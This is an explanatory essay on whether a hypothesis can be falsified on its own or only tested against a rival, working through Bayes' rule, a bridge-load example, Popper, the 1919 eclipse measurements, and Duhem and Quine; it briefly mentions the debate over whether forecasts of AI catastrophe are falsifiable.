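# Falsifiability and rival hypotheses: whether a prediction can be tested on its own or only against a competitor

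## What it means to test a prediction against a rival

A claim is falsifiable if it could conflict with a possible observation. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because observing one black swan would contradict it. "Everything happens for a reason" seems unfalsifiable, since it is hard to think of any observation that would contradict it. Many scientists treat falsifiability as a minimum standard for a serious claim, and calling a claim unfalsifiable is usually a way of dismissing it. Philosophers of science have not settled whether an observation can count against a hypothesis on its own or only in comparison with a stated rival.

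The question matters because critics usually call one claim at a time "unfalsifiable", while evidence often distinguishes a claim from one rival but not from another. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), for example, applies the word to the claim that advanced AI will kill everyone. A normal blood count is evidence against anaemia as the cause of a patient's tiredness, but it does little to help a doctor choose between poor sleep and overwork.

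### Hypotheses, predictions and likelihoods

A hypothesis is a claim about the world that goes beyond what anyone has observed. The obvious way to find out whether it is true is to work out what it implies about what people can observe, and then look, as Hawthorne describes in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*. Those implications are its predictions. Some predictions are certain. For example, if all copper conducts electricity, the next piece of copper will too. Others come with a probability. If a coin is fair, the probability that ten tosses all land heads is 1 in 1,024. A prediction in this sense need not be about the future. A hypothesis about an ancient flood yields predictions about layers of mud that have been in the ground for millennia.

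A hypothesis seldom yields predictions on its own. A doctor who suspects a disease can predict the result of a blood test only by also assuming how the disease changes the blood and how reliably the laboratory measures that change. Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions. They cover instruments, conditions and any other theory the prediction depends on.

Two hypotheses are rivals if they cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* adds that competing hypotheses address the same subject. Two rivals can both be false, though, and the true account may be one that nobody has proposed.

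The term that causes the most trouble is "likelihood", because its statistical meaning differs from its everyday meaning of probability. In statistics, the likelihood of a hypothesis H on an observation E is the probability of E if H is true, written P(E|H). The probability of H given E is a separate quantity, P(H|E). The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrates the difference in *The probabilistic turn* with the example of hearing noise from your attic. The hypothesis that gremlins are bowling up there has a high likelihood, since you would expect noise if they were, but it is still very improbable.

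The likelihood ratio is one hypothesis's likelihood divided by its rival's, and it measures how strongly the observation favours the first hypothesis over the second. A ratio of 20 means the observation was twenty times as probable under the first hypothesis as under the second.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule connects the likelihood ratio to the probabilities of the hypotheses, and its simplest version uses odds. The odds on a racehorse are the probability that it wins divided by the probability that it loses. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), a horse at 7 to 5 on has 7 chances in 12 of winning. Similarly, the odds between two rival hypotheses are the probability of one divided by the probability of the other.

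The rule follows in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability. The probability of H given E is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E:

P(H|E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

By the same definition, the probability that both are true equals P(E|H) × P(H). Substituting gives the usual form of Bayes' theorem:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) / P(E)

Now write this out for two rivals, H1 and H2, and divide one equation by the other. The term P(E) appears in both and cancels:

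P(H1|E) / P(H2|E) = [P(E|H1) / P(E|H2)] × [P(H1) / P(H2)]

In words, the new odds equal the likelihood ratio times the old odds.

Because P(E) cancels, we can compare two stated rivals without calculating it. P(E) is the overall probability of the observation, and calculating it requires knowing how probable E is on every hypothesis that might be true, including those nobody has thought of, which is usually impossible for a scientific theory.

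The formula also implies that an observation can change the odds only through the likelihood ratio, because the old odds describe what people believed before they looked. If the two hypotheses gave the observation the same probability, the ratio is 1, and, as the University of Dundee's *Updating odds* points out, multiplying by 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

### A bridge under load

Suppose three engineers disagree about how much weight an old bridge can hold. A says it fails above 100 tonnes, B says it holds up to 200, and C says it fails at 50. A crew drives trucks weighing 80 tonnes in total onto the bridge, and it stands.

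Engineers A and B expected the bridge to carry 80 tonnes, but each allowed for a hidden crack and gave that result a probability of 0.99. C expected a collapse, but allowed for an error in the calculations and gave the bridge a 0.05 probability of standing. The result therefore favours A over C by a likelihood ratio of 0.99 / 0.05, or about 20 to 1. Between A and B the ratio is 0.99 / 0.99, or 1, so the result does not favour either of them.

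By Bayes' rule, an onlooker's conclusion should also depend on the odds they gave the two hypotheses before seeing the evidence. Someone who had thought C's hypothesis four times as probable as A's should now think A's about five times as probable as C's. Someone who had thought C's a thousand times as probable should still favor it by about 50 to 1. The two onlookers can agree completely about the weight of the evidence and still disagree about the bridge because they started with different odds.

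The table shows what happens to an onlooker who began with no preference among the three and ruled out any fourth possibility.

| Engineer | Hypothesis | Probability of standing at 80 tonnes | Probability of the hypothesis before the test | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fails above 100 tonnes | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| B | Holds to 200 tonnes | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.49 |
| C | Fails at 50 tonnes | 0.05 | 0.33 | 0.02 |

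The probability of A's hypothesis has risen from one in three to nearly one in two, and A could fairly report that the test supported it. But all of that gain came from C's share. An onlooker who had dismissed C before the test and split the probability evenly between A and B would have put A's hypothesis at one half both before and after it. By this arithmetic, whether the 80-tonne test on the bridge supports A's hypothesis depends on which rivals are considered.

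A and B can still be tested against each other. The crew's 80-tonne test could not separate them because they agree about that load, but they disagree about 150 tonnes. Suppose that, given the first result, the probability that the bridge carries 150 tonnes is 0.05 under A and 0.99 under B. If the bridge stands, the result favours B by about 20 to 1. If it falls, the ratio is 0.95 to 0.01, or 95 to 1 in favour of A. However, if A is right, the 150-tonne test would probably destroy the bridge.

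Engineers face a version of this trade-off when they test bridges. In a proof load test, they put a heavy load on a bridge to show that it can bear the expected traffic, but too heavy a load can damage it. *Structural reliability updating on the basis of proof load testing* describes a method that combines laboratory and field results and uses Bayesian calculation to revise the structure's estimated reliability after each load it carries successfully.

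The likelihoods in the example depend on auxiliary assumptions, above all that the trucks really weighed 80 tonnes. If a faulty scale had overstated the load and the trucks weighed only 45 tonnes, C too would have predicted that the bridge would stand, and the result would not have favoured anyone's view over another's. But the likelihoods need not be exact. If C gave only a range, say 0.01 to 0.10, the result would still favour A by between about 10 to 1 and 99 to 1.

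If, under C, the bridge had had no chance of standing, C's likelihood would have been zero. Multiplying any prior odds by zero gives zero, so C would have been ruled out, however plausible it had seemed. In Bayes' rule, falsification is this extreme case, in which we observe something the hypothesis excluded. In less extreme cases, evidence can push a hypothesis's probability arbitrarily close to zero without contradicting the hypothesis.

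This usually takes several observations. When tests are independent, meaning that under each hypothesis the result of one doesn't change the probabilities for the next, their likelihood ratios multiply. Sober's example is a woman who takes a tuberculosis test. The test is positive for 96 percent of people with the disease and 2 percent of people without it, a likelihood ratio of 48. If her chance of having the disease was 1 in 1,000 before the test, a positive result raises it only to a little under 5 percent. A second, independent positive multiplies the odds by 48 again, raising her chance to about 70 percent. Driving the same trucks back onto the bridge would add much less evidence. Whatever let the bridge stand the first time, whether sound steel or a faulty scale, would very probably let it stand again, so even C would now predict that it will hold.

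### A property of one hypothesis and a relation between two

Logicians distinguish one-place predicates, such as "is made of steel", which describe a single thing, from two-place predicates, such as "is a sibling of", which relate two things. "Falsifiable", as the philosopher Karl Popper defined it, is a one-place predicate. A hypothesis is falsifiable if it is logically incompatible with at least one possible observation report, so we can apply the definition without mentioning a rival.

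Testability against a rival is a relation between two hypotheses. Lutz (2011), in *On a Contrastive Criterion of Testability II*, formally defines one hypothesis as testable against another, given a set of auxiliary assumptions, if some possible observation has a probability under both hypotheses and the two probabilities differ. Lutz notes that the relation is symmetric. If one hypothesis is testable against a second, the second is testable against the first to the same extent.

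Falsifiability is not symmetric in this way. "This bridge will never fall" is falsifiable because a collapse would contradict it, but "This bridge will fall one day" is not, because however long the bridge has stood, it may still fall later. Yet the two can be tested against each other, given some assumption about how bridges age. Under the first, a collapse next year has a probability of zero, and under the second it has a small positive probability, so each year the bridge stands counts slightly in favour of the first.

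A hypothesis can be testable against a rival even if it is not falsifiable in the strict sense. For example, no sequence of tosses contradicts the hypothesis that a coin is fair, because a fair coin can produce any sequence. But that hypothesis is easy to test against the rival claim that the coin lands heads nine times in ten. Ten heads in a row have a probability of about 0.35 under the rival and about 0.001 if the coin is fair, so they favour the biased coin by more than 350 to 1.

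The opposite case needs a more contrived example. Suppose one engineer believes that the bridge cannot bear more than 100 tonnes and that an undetectable angel lives under it, while a colleague accepts the same limit but denies the angel. Both views are falsifiable, because each rules out the bridge standing under a load of 120 tonnes, but no observation could favour one over the other.

So calling a hypothesis "unfalsifiable" can mean two different things. It may mean that no possible observation would contradict the hypothesis, which is a criticism of that hypothesis alone. Or it may mean that the hypothesis and some alternative, often an unstated one, lead people to expect the same observations, in which case the criticism applies equally to the alternative. Neither criticism settles whether the hypothesis is true. C's view of the bridge was clearly testable and is probably false, and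 a hypothesis could be true even if no observation could ever distinguish it from its rivals.

### Where philosophers divide

Philosophers and statisticians disagree about whether a prediction can be tested on its own or only against a rival. Popper held that an observation can refute a single hypothesis without a rival. Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine argued that a hypothesis is tested together with auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that something in the group is wrong but not which part. Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend drew on the history of science and linked the rejection of a theory to the presence of a better one. Sober and the likelihoodists, who measure evidence by likelihood ratios alone, conclude that every test compares hypotheses.

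Others, in a statistical tradition that runs from Ronald Fisher to Deborah Mayo and Andrew Gelman, hold by contrast that a researcher can test a hypothesis without stating a rival. Sober asked whether a hypothesis that yields only probabilities can still be falsified, and Mayo answered in *Comment on Falsification* (2012) that it can. Bayesians hold that a hypothesis always has at least one rival, the claim that it is false, which covers everything else that might be true.

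People disagree in the same way about whether forecasts of AI catastrophe (human extinction, or a comparable permanent disaster, caused by advanced AI) are falsifiable. Critics judge the forecast by itself, while defenders ask which rival forecast the critics have in mind.

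## Popper: a theory can be refuted without a rival

As a young man in Vienna, Karl Popper had friends who admired Marx, Freud and Freud's former colleague Alfred Adler. Popper (1962), in *Science; Conjectures and Refutations*, recalled that they were most impressed by how much these theories seemed to explain. They took whatever happened as further confirmation. Popper came to regard this as a weakness. A theory that fits every possible event gives no reason to expect one event rather than another. He contrasted these theories with Einstein's theory of gravitation, which predicted a definite figure that astronomers could check during an eclipse.

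Popper turned the contrast into a criterion, first in German in 1934 and then in English in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959). A theory belongs to empirical science only if experience could refute it. "It will rain here tomorrow" passes, while "It will rain or not rain here tomorrow" fails. Popper meant the criterion to separate two kinds of meaningful statement, and he complained that critics kept attributing to him the view that statements that fail it are meaningless.

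### Universal claims and existence claims

Popper asked for refutability rather than proof because no amount of evidence can prove a scientific law. One black swan refutes "All swans are white", but no number of white ones can prove it, because the claim covers every swan, past, present and future.

By contrast, one black swan would prove "There is a black swan", but no search could refute it, since the bird may be somewhere nobody has looked. Such claims become refutable once they are limited to a place and time. Anyone could refute "There is a black swan on this pond now" by looking at the pond. Similarly, "This bridge will fall one day" becomes refutable once someone adds a date.

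Popper argued that scientific laws are universal claims and that we can restate each one as a prohibition. The law of conservation of energy, for example, becomes "There is no perpetual motion machine." A law can be refuted because it prohibits things, and the more it prohibits, the more information it gives about the world.

By this standard a bare existence claim is not scientific, though it can become testable as part of a larger theory. An apparent counterexample is the element with atomic number 72, which chemists looked for because the periodic table implied that it existed. Popper replied that their searches failed until the physicist Niels Bohr deduced several of the element's properties from his theory of the atom. Chemists then knew what to look for, and they found hafnium.

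### How a refutation works

Popper used the term "basic statements" for the reports that can refute a theory. A basic statement asserts that an observable event is happening at a particular place and time, such as "There is a black swan on this pond now." A theory can be falsifiable even if every basic statement that contradicts it is false.

The step from the observation to the refutation is a form of deduction that logicians call modus tollens. Write t for the theory and p for a prediction that follows from it:

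If t, then p. Not p. Therefore, not t.

The argument involves no probabilities and no second theory. If the premises are true, t is false, even if nobody knows what to believe instead. This is the strongest reason to think that an observation can count against a hypothesis by itself.

In practice, t has to stand for more than a law. "All swans are white" does not imply that anyone will see a white swan, because it doesn't imply that there are any swans. To get a prediction, we have to add a statement about the circumstances, such as "There is a swan on this pond." Popper accepted that a failed prediction refutes the combination of the law and the added statement without showing which of them is wrong, a difficulty that Duhem and Quine made central to their arguments.

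The second premise, "not p", also needs support. Logic can show that a report contradicts a theory but not that the report is true. Popper held that scientists can always test a report further but stop when they reach one that is easy to check and that they agree to accept. He compared this agreement to a jury's verdict, which answers a question of fact under rules of procedure and which a court can later overturn. So a refutation is deductively valid but no more certain than the report it rests on.

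Popper also thought that scientists should abandon a theory only when they find an effect that others can reproduce, and when a modest hypothesis describing that effect has passed tests of its own. One stray report is not enough. For "All ravens are black", such a hypothesis might be that a family of white ravens lives in the New York zoo, which anyone can check by going there.

The zoo hypothesis is strictly a rival to "All ravens are black", since they cannot both be true. But it does not explain why ravens have the colours they do, or predict anything about ravens elsewhere. Popper therefore requires only that scientists be able to describe what went wrong, even if they have no better theory.

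### The ban on ad hoc rescues

A defender can protect any theory from any observation. Popper listed four ways to do it: add an ad hoc assumption, redefine a term, question the experimenter's reliability, or question the competence of the theorist who derived the prediction. He admitted that all four are logically permissible but proposed a methodological rule against them. Under this rule, scientists may add an auxiliary assumption only if it makes the theory more open to refutation.

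Popper's example of a bad way to rescue a theory comes from nineteenth-century physics. Physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it but found no sign of it. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then suggested that objects moving through the ether shrink by just enough to hide the effect. Popper first wrote that this assumption had no testable consequences of its own. He later accepted the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum's correction that it did, but kept the example because the assumption was still less testable than Einstein's relativity. His example of a good auxiliary assumption was Wolfgang Pauli's exclusion principle, that no two electrons in an atom can be in the same state. It made the older quantum theory more precise, so more observations could conflict with the theory.

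In the bridge example, Engineer C expected the bridge to fail at 50 tonnes. When it survives 80, C might blame the scale that weighed the trucks. Popper's rule allows this, because the crew can weigh the trucks again. C might instead say that the bridge fails at 50 tonnes unless something holds it up. The rule forbids this change, because the amended view excludes no possible result.

Popper accepted an awkward consequence of the rule, which is that nobody can tell whether a theory is falsifiable in practice just by examining its wording. The answer also depends on how its supporters respond when predictions fail. Calling a theory "unfalsifiable" can therefore be a criticism of its supporters' conduct as much as of the theory itself.

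### Degrees of falsifiability

Some theories are easier to refute than others. Popper compared them by asking whether everything that would refute one would also refute the other. He illustrated this with four claims about orbits:

- All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles.
- All planets move in circles.
- All heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in ellipses.
- All planets move in ellipses.

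A circle is a special kind of ellipse, and planets are only some of the heavenly bodies. So any observation that refutes "All planets move in ellipses" also refutes the other three claims, and "All heavenly bodies move in circles" is the easiest to refute. The method cannot rank every pair. A planet in an elongated orbit would refute "All planets move in circles" but not "All heavenly bodies move in ellipses", while a comet on a closed path that was not an ellipse would refute the second claim but not the first.

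A claim that is easier to refute is also less probable, because there are more ways for it to be false. Popper concluded that scientists who want informative theories should prefer the most testable theory that has survived so far, rather than look for probable ones. Theories can be ranked this way without being rivals. For example, if all heavenly bodies with closed orbits move in circles, the other three claims are true too.

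### Probability statements

Claims about probability are the hardest case for Popper. As the coin example showed, the hypothesis that a coin is fair rules out no finite run of tosses. In 1934 Popper wrote that this looked fatal to his account, because physicists constantly relied on probability hypotheses and plainly knew when to give them up.

Popper showed what goes wrong if nobody ever gives up probability hypotheses. If particles move entirely at random and the universe lasts long enough, then at some time all the particles in some region will, by chance, move for a while just as the law of gravity requires. A believer in randomness could say that we live in such a period, and could explain away any other regularity the same way.

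Popper's solution was another rule of method, which forbids explaining a reproducible effect as an accumulation of accidents. The molecules of a gas might all gather by chance in one corner of their container for a moment. A physicist who saw this once could not make it happen again and could not rule out a mistake. But if physicists could produce the effect at will, they should treat the hypothesis of random motion as refuted.

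The rule seems to need an arbitrary line between results that are improbable enough to count and results that are not. Popper argued that the line's exact position hardly matters in large samples. In a million tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads will fall within 1,350 of half a million with a probability of about 0.993. For a fair coin to land outside the range only once in a billion such trials, the range has to extend only about 3,050 heads either side, or 0.3 percent of the tosses. A coin that repeatedly lands heads 51 percent of the time fails by either standard. In a hundred tosses, however, the same change of standard widens the range from about 13 heads either side to about 30. A result of 70 heads would then lead us to reject the hypothesis that the coin is fair by the first standard but not by the second.

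So Popper could treat probability hypotheses as falsifiable, but their refutation is no longer a deduction, and anyone who follows the rule will occasionally reject a true hypothesis. In a 1972 note he welcomed the philosopher Donald Gillies's more exact rule for the same purpose.

Sober concluded instead that falsifiability is the wrong criterion of testability, because the hypothesis that a coin is fair is obviously testable but not falsifiable. Lutz agrees only in part, arguing that for hypotheses whose predictions are certain, falsifiability is the only criterion that satisfies the conditions Sober's own arguments presuppose. Hypotheses that yield only probabilities need, in Lutz's view, a broader criterion that includes falsifiability as a special case. This would make Popper's account incomplete, but a researcher could still assess one hypothesis at a time.

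Any exact sequence of a thousand heads and tails has the same tiny probability if the coin is fair, so improbability alone cannot refute the hypothesis that it is fair. Popper noticed this and said that the tester must extract a suitable summary from the record, such as the proportion of heads. The natural reason to choose that summary is that coins can be biased, and a bias would show up in the proportion of heads. If that is why the tester chose it, the tester has already been thinking about rivals, though without naming one.

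### How free of rivals the view is

Popper wanted to say how well a theory had stood up to tests, as well as whether it had failed one. In an appendix to *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he compared the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis with its probability when the hypothesis is not assumed:

[P(E|H) − P(E)] / [P(E|H) + P(E)]

The result lies between −1 and 1. It is zero if the hypothesis makes no difference to the probability of the evidence, and close to 1 if the evidence is very probable given the hypothesis and very improbable otherwise. In an addendum to *Conjectures and Refutations* (1962), Popper uses the same comparison to measure the severity of a test. A test is severe if the theory predicts something that would otherwise be surprising. Popper also required that the evidence come from a sincere attempt to refute the hypothesis, a condition that no formula can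 capture. Without this condition, supporters of the hypothesis could simply collect favourable cases.

His own example uses the coin again. The probability that a fair coin lands heads within 1,350 of half a million times in a million tosses is 0.993. Within 13.5 of 50 in a hundred tosses, it is about the same. Yet the first result is far more impressive, because it is far more precise. To calculate P(E), Popper assumed that, without the hypothesis, every possible number of heads was equally probable. That makes P(E) about 0.0027 for the long run and 0.27 for the short one, and the measure comes to 0.99 and 0.57. (Popper gives 0.76 for the second, apparently because he used half the correct value of P(E).)

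As in Bayes' rule, P(E) is the average of the probabilities that every hypothesis under consideration gives to the evidence, weighted by how probable each hypothesis is. Popper's assumption that every number of heads is equally probable amounts to such an average, because it gives the same figures as averaging over coins with every possible bias. His measure therefore compares the fair coin with a population of biased ones.

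On Popper's measure, too, how strongly the 80-tonne test supports A's view of the bridge depends on the rivals. For an onlooker who gave A, B and C equal probability, P(E) is about 0.68 and the measure is 0.19. For one who had already dismissed C, P(E) is 0.99 and the measure is zero. Popper would have objected to using an onlooker's opinions, because he regarded P(E) as a matter of logic. But logic doesn't provide a neutral figure for the chance that an old bridge carries 80 tonnes. Mayo later defined severity differently, partly to avoid this dependence.

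Popper also described science as a competition between theories. He wrote that scientists choose the theory that best holds its own against others. In a footnote, he added that a falsifying experiment is usually a crucial experiment, one designed to decide between two theories. It uses a point on which the theories differ to refute at least one of them. In most cases, he wrote, scientists have another hypothesis ready before they refute the first.

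Popper's "usually" and "in most cases" leave room for refutation without a rival. He thought that rivals help scientists decide where to look and what to adopt afterwards. He did not think that the refutation itself depends on them, and modus tollens supports him. However, his measure of how strongly a passed test supports a theory does depend on rivals, because it requires a value for P(E), and that value depends on the alternatives.

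### The eclipse of 1919

The eclipse that impressed Popper is a good test of this, because one measurement refuted some hypotheses and supported another. *The 1919 Eclipse Results That Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors* (Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody, 2020) describes three hypotheses about starlight that passes close to the Sun. If gravity does not affect light, the starlight is not deflected. If light has weight but space is not curved, the Sun should bend light at its edge by 0.87 arcseconds, which astronomers called the Newtonian value. Einstein's general theory of relativity, in which space-time is curved, doubles this to 1.75. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so even Einstein's figure is about the width of a small coin seen from two kilometres away. Einstein's theory had no adjustable quantity that could have changed the prediction.

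Stars near the Sun are visible only during a total eclipse. The astronomers planned to photograph them during the eclipse of 29 May 1919, photograph the same stars at night some months earlier or later, and measure how far their images had shifted. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, supported two British expeditions. Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson took two telescopes to Sobral in Brazil, an astrograph and a smaller 4-inch instrument. Arthur Eddington and Edwin Cottingham took another astrograph to the island of Príncipe, off West Africa.

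Clouds covered Príncipe for much of the eclipse. According to *A Century of Light-Bending Measurements* (2020), Eddington took 16 glass photographic plates, but only two were usable, and they showed just five stars. The sky at Sobral was mostly clear, and the 4-inch telescope produced seven good plates. The Sobral astrograph produced 16 measurable plates, but their star images were blurred.

The table shows the three results and how far each is from the three predictions in standard deviations, the usual unit of measurement error. A result more than about three standard deviations from a prediction is very hard to reconcile with it.

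| Plates | Measured deflection (arcseconds) | Distance from 1.75 (Einstein) | Distance from 0.87 (Newtonian) | Distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobral, 4-inch | 1.98 ± 0.18 | 1.3 | 6.2 | 11.0 |
| Príncipe, astrograph | 1.61 ± 0.45 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Sobral, astrograph | 0.93 or 1.52 | no stated error | no stated error | no stated error |

The Sobral astrograph is the controversial case, because 0.93 is close to the Newtonian value. The team knew beforehand that temperature changes during the eclipse might affect the mirror that fed light into the telescope. The telescope was out of focus during the eclipse and back in focus that evening, though nobody had adjusted it. The plates gave 0.93 if the fault had changed the scale of the photographs, and 1.52 if it had only distorted the images. The astronomers could not tell which had happened or put a reliable margin of error on either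 figure, so they published the measurements but left them out of the result.

In *Not Only Because of Theory* (2007), the physicist Daniel Kennefick found that Eddington seems to have taken no part in discarding the awkward plates, though later writers accused him of doing so to save Einstein's theory, which he already believed. Dyson's team at Greenwich analysed the Sobral plates, and the data sheets record the decision to reject the astrograph's results in what looks like Dyson's handwriting. *100 years of the first experimental test of General Relativity* (2019) points out that Dyson did not share Eddington's bias towards Einstein.

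The most influential criticism came in 1980 from the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour. They argued that the rejected plates were about as good as the ones from Príncipe, and that with all three sets included the best estimate would fall between the Newtonian value and Einstein's. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody rechecked the published measurements and found a mistake. Earman and Glymour had taken the spread among the Sobral astrograph's individual results, 0.48 arcseconds, as the uncertainty of their average. That spread doesn't include the effect of a fault that shifted all the plates together, which the astronomers suspected had happened. At Príncipe the spread was only 0.22, but Eddington had allowed for such faults and stated a total uncertainty of 0.45.

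The conclusion holds even with the disputed plates included. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody tried the standard ways of combining all three sets, and each gave a value slightly above Einstein's. As a rough check, taking the disputed figure at face value, as 0.93 ± 0.48, and weighting each set by its precision gives a combined deflection of about 1.82. The Príncipe plates are lost, but in 1979 astronomers re-measured most of the surviving Sobral plates and confirmed that the original team had recorded the stars' positions reliably.

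The Príncipe result alone excluded only the hypothesis of no deflection. If its errors followed a bell curve, it favoured Einstein's value over zero by nearly 600 to 1, but over the Newtonian value by less than 4 to 1. The Sobral 4-inch plates excluded both zero and the Newtonian value of 0.87 arcseconds. Neither set could distinguish Einstein's theory from another theory that predicted the same deflection. *Shadow of the Moon and general relativity* (2019) notes that Eddington was already considering extensions of general relativity, based on work by the mathematician Hermann Weyl, that would have left the predicted deflection essentially unchanged. The results could show at most that two hypotheses were wrong and that Einstein's might be right.

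Earman and Glymour also objected that Eddington had set up a "false trichotomy" by considering only three possibilities. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody reply that no other theory had strong justification at the time. The objection somewhat weakens the claim that the eclipse proved Einstein right, since a fourth theory might have predicted 1.9. It does much less to weaken the refutation of the Newtonian value. A measurement of 1.98 ± 0.18 conflicts with a prediction of 0.87 no matter how many other theories there are, and would do so even if Einstein had never proposed his. This supports Popper's claim that a refutation needs no rival.

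But the measurements conflicted with the Newtonian value only if the Sun's gravity alone had shifted the images. Someone who wanted to keep that value could attribute the rest of the shift to the Earth's atmosphere or to an undetected fault in the telescope. Astronomers discussed several atmospheric explanations at the time, and Dyson did not finally rule out a hidden error until astronomers in Australia had measured the deflection again during the 1922 eclipse.

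## Duhem and Quine: only groups of assumptions are tested

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, a chapter of his book *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906), that an experiment in physics can never refute a single hypothesis, only the whole group of theories that the physicist used to derive the prediction. His argument explains why someone could blame the 1919 result on the atmosphere or the telescope.

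### Duhem's argument

One of Duhem's examples was an experiment on polarised light, in which the vibrations all lie in one direction. The physicist Franz Neumann had assumed that this direction is parallel to what physicists call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener worked out that, if Neumann was right, a polarised beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and form alternate dark and light bands. Wiener ran the experiment, found no such bands and concluded that Neumann was wrong.

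But Wiener could not have derived the bands from Neumann's assumption alone. He also assumed that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that its brightness depends on the average kinetic energy of those vibrations, and that the darkening of a photographic plate indicates brightness. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's assumption is consistent with Wiener's result if brightness depends on average potential energy instead.

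Write H for the hypothesis under test, A for all the auxiliary assumptions and O for the prediction:

If H and A, then O. Not O. Therefore, H and A are not both true.

This is modus tollens again, but it shows only that at least one assumption in the group is false, without identifying which one. If the group has ten assumptions, there are 1,023 combinations of true and false in which at least one is false, and the failed prediction is logically compatible with all of them. A physicist who insists that H is the false one is assuming that everything in A is true. Duhem added that the refutation is then only as good as the physicist's confidence in A.

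Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor rather than a watchmaker. A watchmaker can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel, but a doctor must infer what is wrong from symptoms that affect the whole body. Duhem thought the problem was less visible in a science such as physiology, where an experimenter can cut a nerve and see whether the limb still moves, but even a physiologist who reads a thermometer relies on the physics behind it.

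Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, thinks the argument applies to some laws but not others. He accepts it for Newton's first law, that a body moves at constant velocity unless a force acts on it, because the law predicts nothing observable until we add which forces are acting. But he thinks Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses with the Sun at one focus, is falsifiable by itself, because enough observed positions off the ellipse would contradict it. Duhem could reply that astronomers obtain those positions with telescopes and correct them for the bending of light in the atmosphere, so the observations test Kepler's law only together with the theory of optics. Gillies's exception holds only once everyone has agreed to accept the observed positions, a kind of agreement Popper compared to a jury's verdict.

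*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Popper's approach by arguing that scientists can also measure how well each auxiliary assumption has withstood its own tests, and use the result when deciding what to change.

### Why Duhem denied that any experiment is crucial

Duhem's second argument concerns experiments meant to decide between rival hypotheses. Francis Bacon hoped that scientists could list every hypothesis that might explain a phenomenon, refute all but one by experiment, and so establish the remaining one as certain. Duhem replied that no experiment in physics can do this, and he used a measurement of the speed of light as his example.

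Newton and his followers held that light consists of fast particles. Christiaan Huygens, and later Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel, held that it consists of waves in the ether. Both theories could explain why light bends when it enters water. To account for the amount of bending, the particle theory required light to travel about a third faster in water than in air, while the wave theory required it to travel about a quarter slower.

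In 1850 Léon Foucault compared the speeds of light in air and in water. He used a rotating mirror, which turns a difference in travel time into a difference in position. Light that had passed through air formed a colourless spot, and light that had passed through water formed a greenish spot to the right of it. This meant that light travels more slowly in water. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, thought such a result would prove that light is a wave.

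Duhem objected that the experiment had compared two whole systems of optics. To derive the higher speed in water, Newton's followers had to assume that particles of light exist and also make assumptions about how water attracts and repels them. Duhem thought physicists could have built a particle theory that agreed with Foucault's result if they had cared enough to try.

He then supposed, for the sake of argument, that everything else in each system was beyond doubt. The result would refute the particle hypothesis but still would not prove the wave hypothesis, because there might be a third possibility. James Clerk Maxwell had provided one, that light is a periodic electrical disturbance. A geometer can prove a theorem by refuting its negation, since one of the two has to be true. Two hypotheses in physics seldom cover all the possibilities, and a physicist can never be sure of having listed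 every alternative.

This argument rules out Bacon's version of a crucial experiment but not a more modest one. Gillies, like Popper, calls an experiment crucial if it must count against one of two theories, without assuming that the other is true. Cassini (2015) likewise defends crucial experiments against Duhem, arguing that they can support one theory and count against its rivals even when they do not give sufficient reason to accept or reject any of them. Foucault's result strongly favoured the wave system over Newton's, but gave no reason to prefer waves in an ether to Maxwell's electrical disturbances, which also travel more slowly in water.

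Duhem thought it could be unreasonable to keep a theory even when logic allowed it. Jean-Baptiste Biot had defended the particle theory of light for years by adjusting its auxiliary assumptions, and gave it up after Foucault's experiment. Duhem wrote that logic had not forced Biot to do so, but that holding out longer would have shown a lack of "good sense". He offered no rule for recognising good sense, and it seems to be a fallible guide. Gillies points out that in 1915 Duhem himself dismissed Einstein's theory of relativity as an aberration of the German mind.

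### Quine's stronger claim

The American philosopher W. V. Quine went much further than Duhem, although philosophers often group their views together as "the Duhem-Quine thesis". Quine (1951), in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism*, wrote that our statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body". Duhem had limited the group being tested to the physical theories behind one prediction, while Quine extended it to the whole of science, including mathematics and logic.

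Quine concluded that no statement is immune to revision, not even a law of logic. He noted that some people had proposed giving up the law of excluded middle, which says that every statement is either true or false, to simplify quantum mechanics. He also concluded that anyone can hold any statement true "come what may" by making drastic enough changes to their other beliefs. For example, someone determined to deny that there are brick houses on a certain street could, on seeing them, claim to be hallucinating.

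The second conclusion is the one that threatens Popper's view, because it implies that any hypothesis can be rescued from refutation. It also had a large influence outside philosophy. Ariew describes how sociologists of science assumed it was true and inferred that social factors must explain why scientists adopt the theories they do.

Grünbaum (1962), in *The falsifiability of theories*, attacked this claim mainly on logical grounds. Suppose that H and A together imply O, and O fails. Then H and A are not both true. But to rescue H, its defender needs a new set of assumptions, A′, such that H and A′ together imply what people actually observed. The failure of O does not guarantee that such a set exists. A defender could use the observation report itself as A′, but then H would play no part in explaining the result. Grünbaum therefore argued that the defender has to produce a non-trivial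 A′ in each case.

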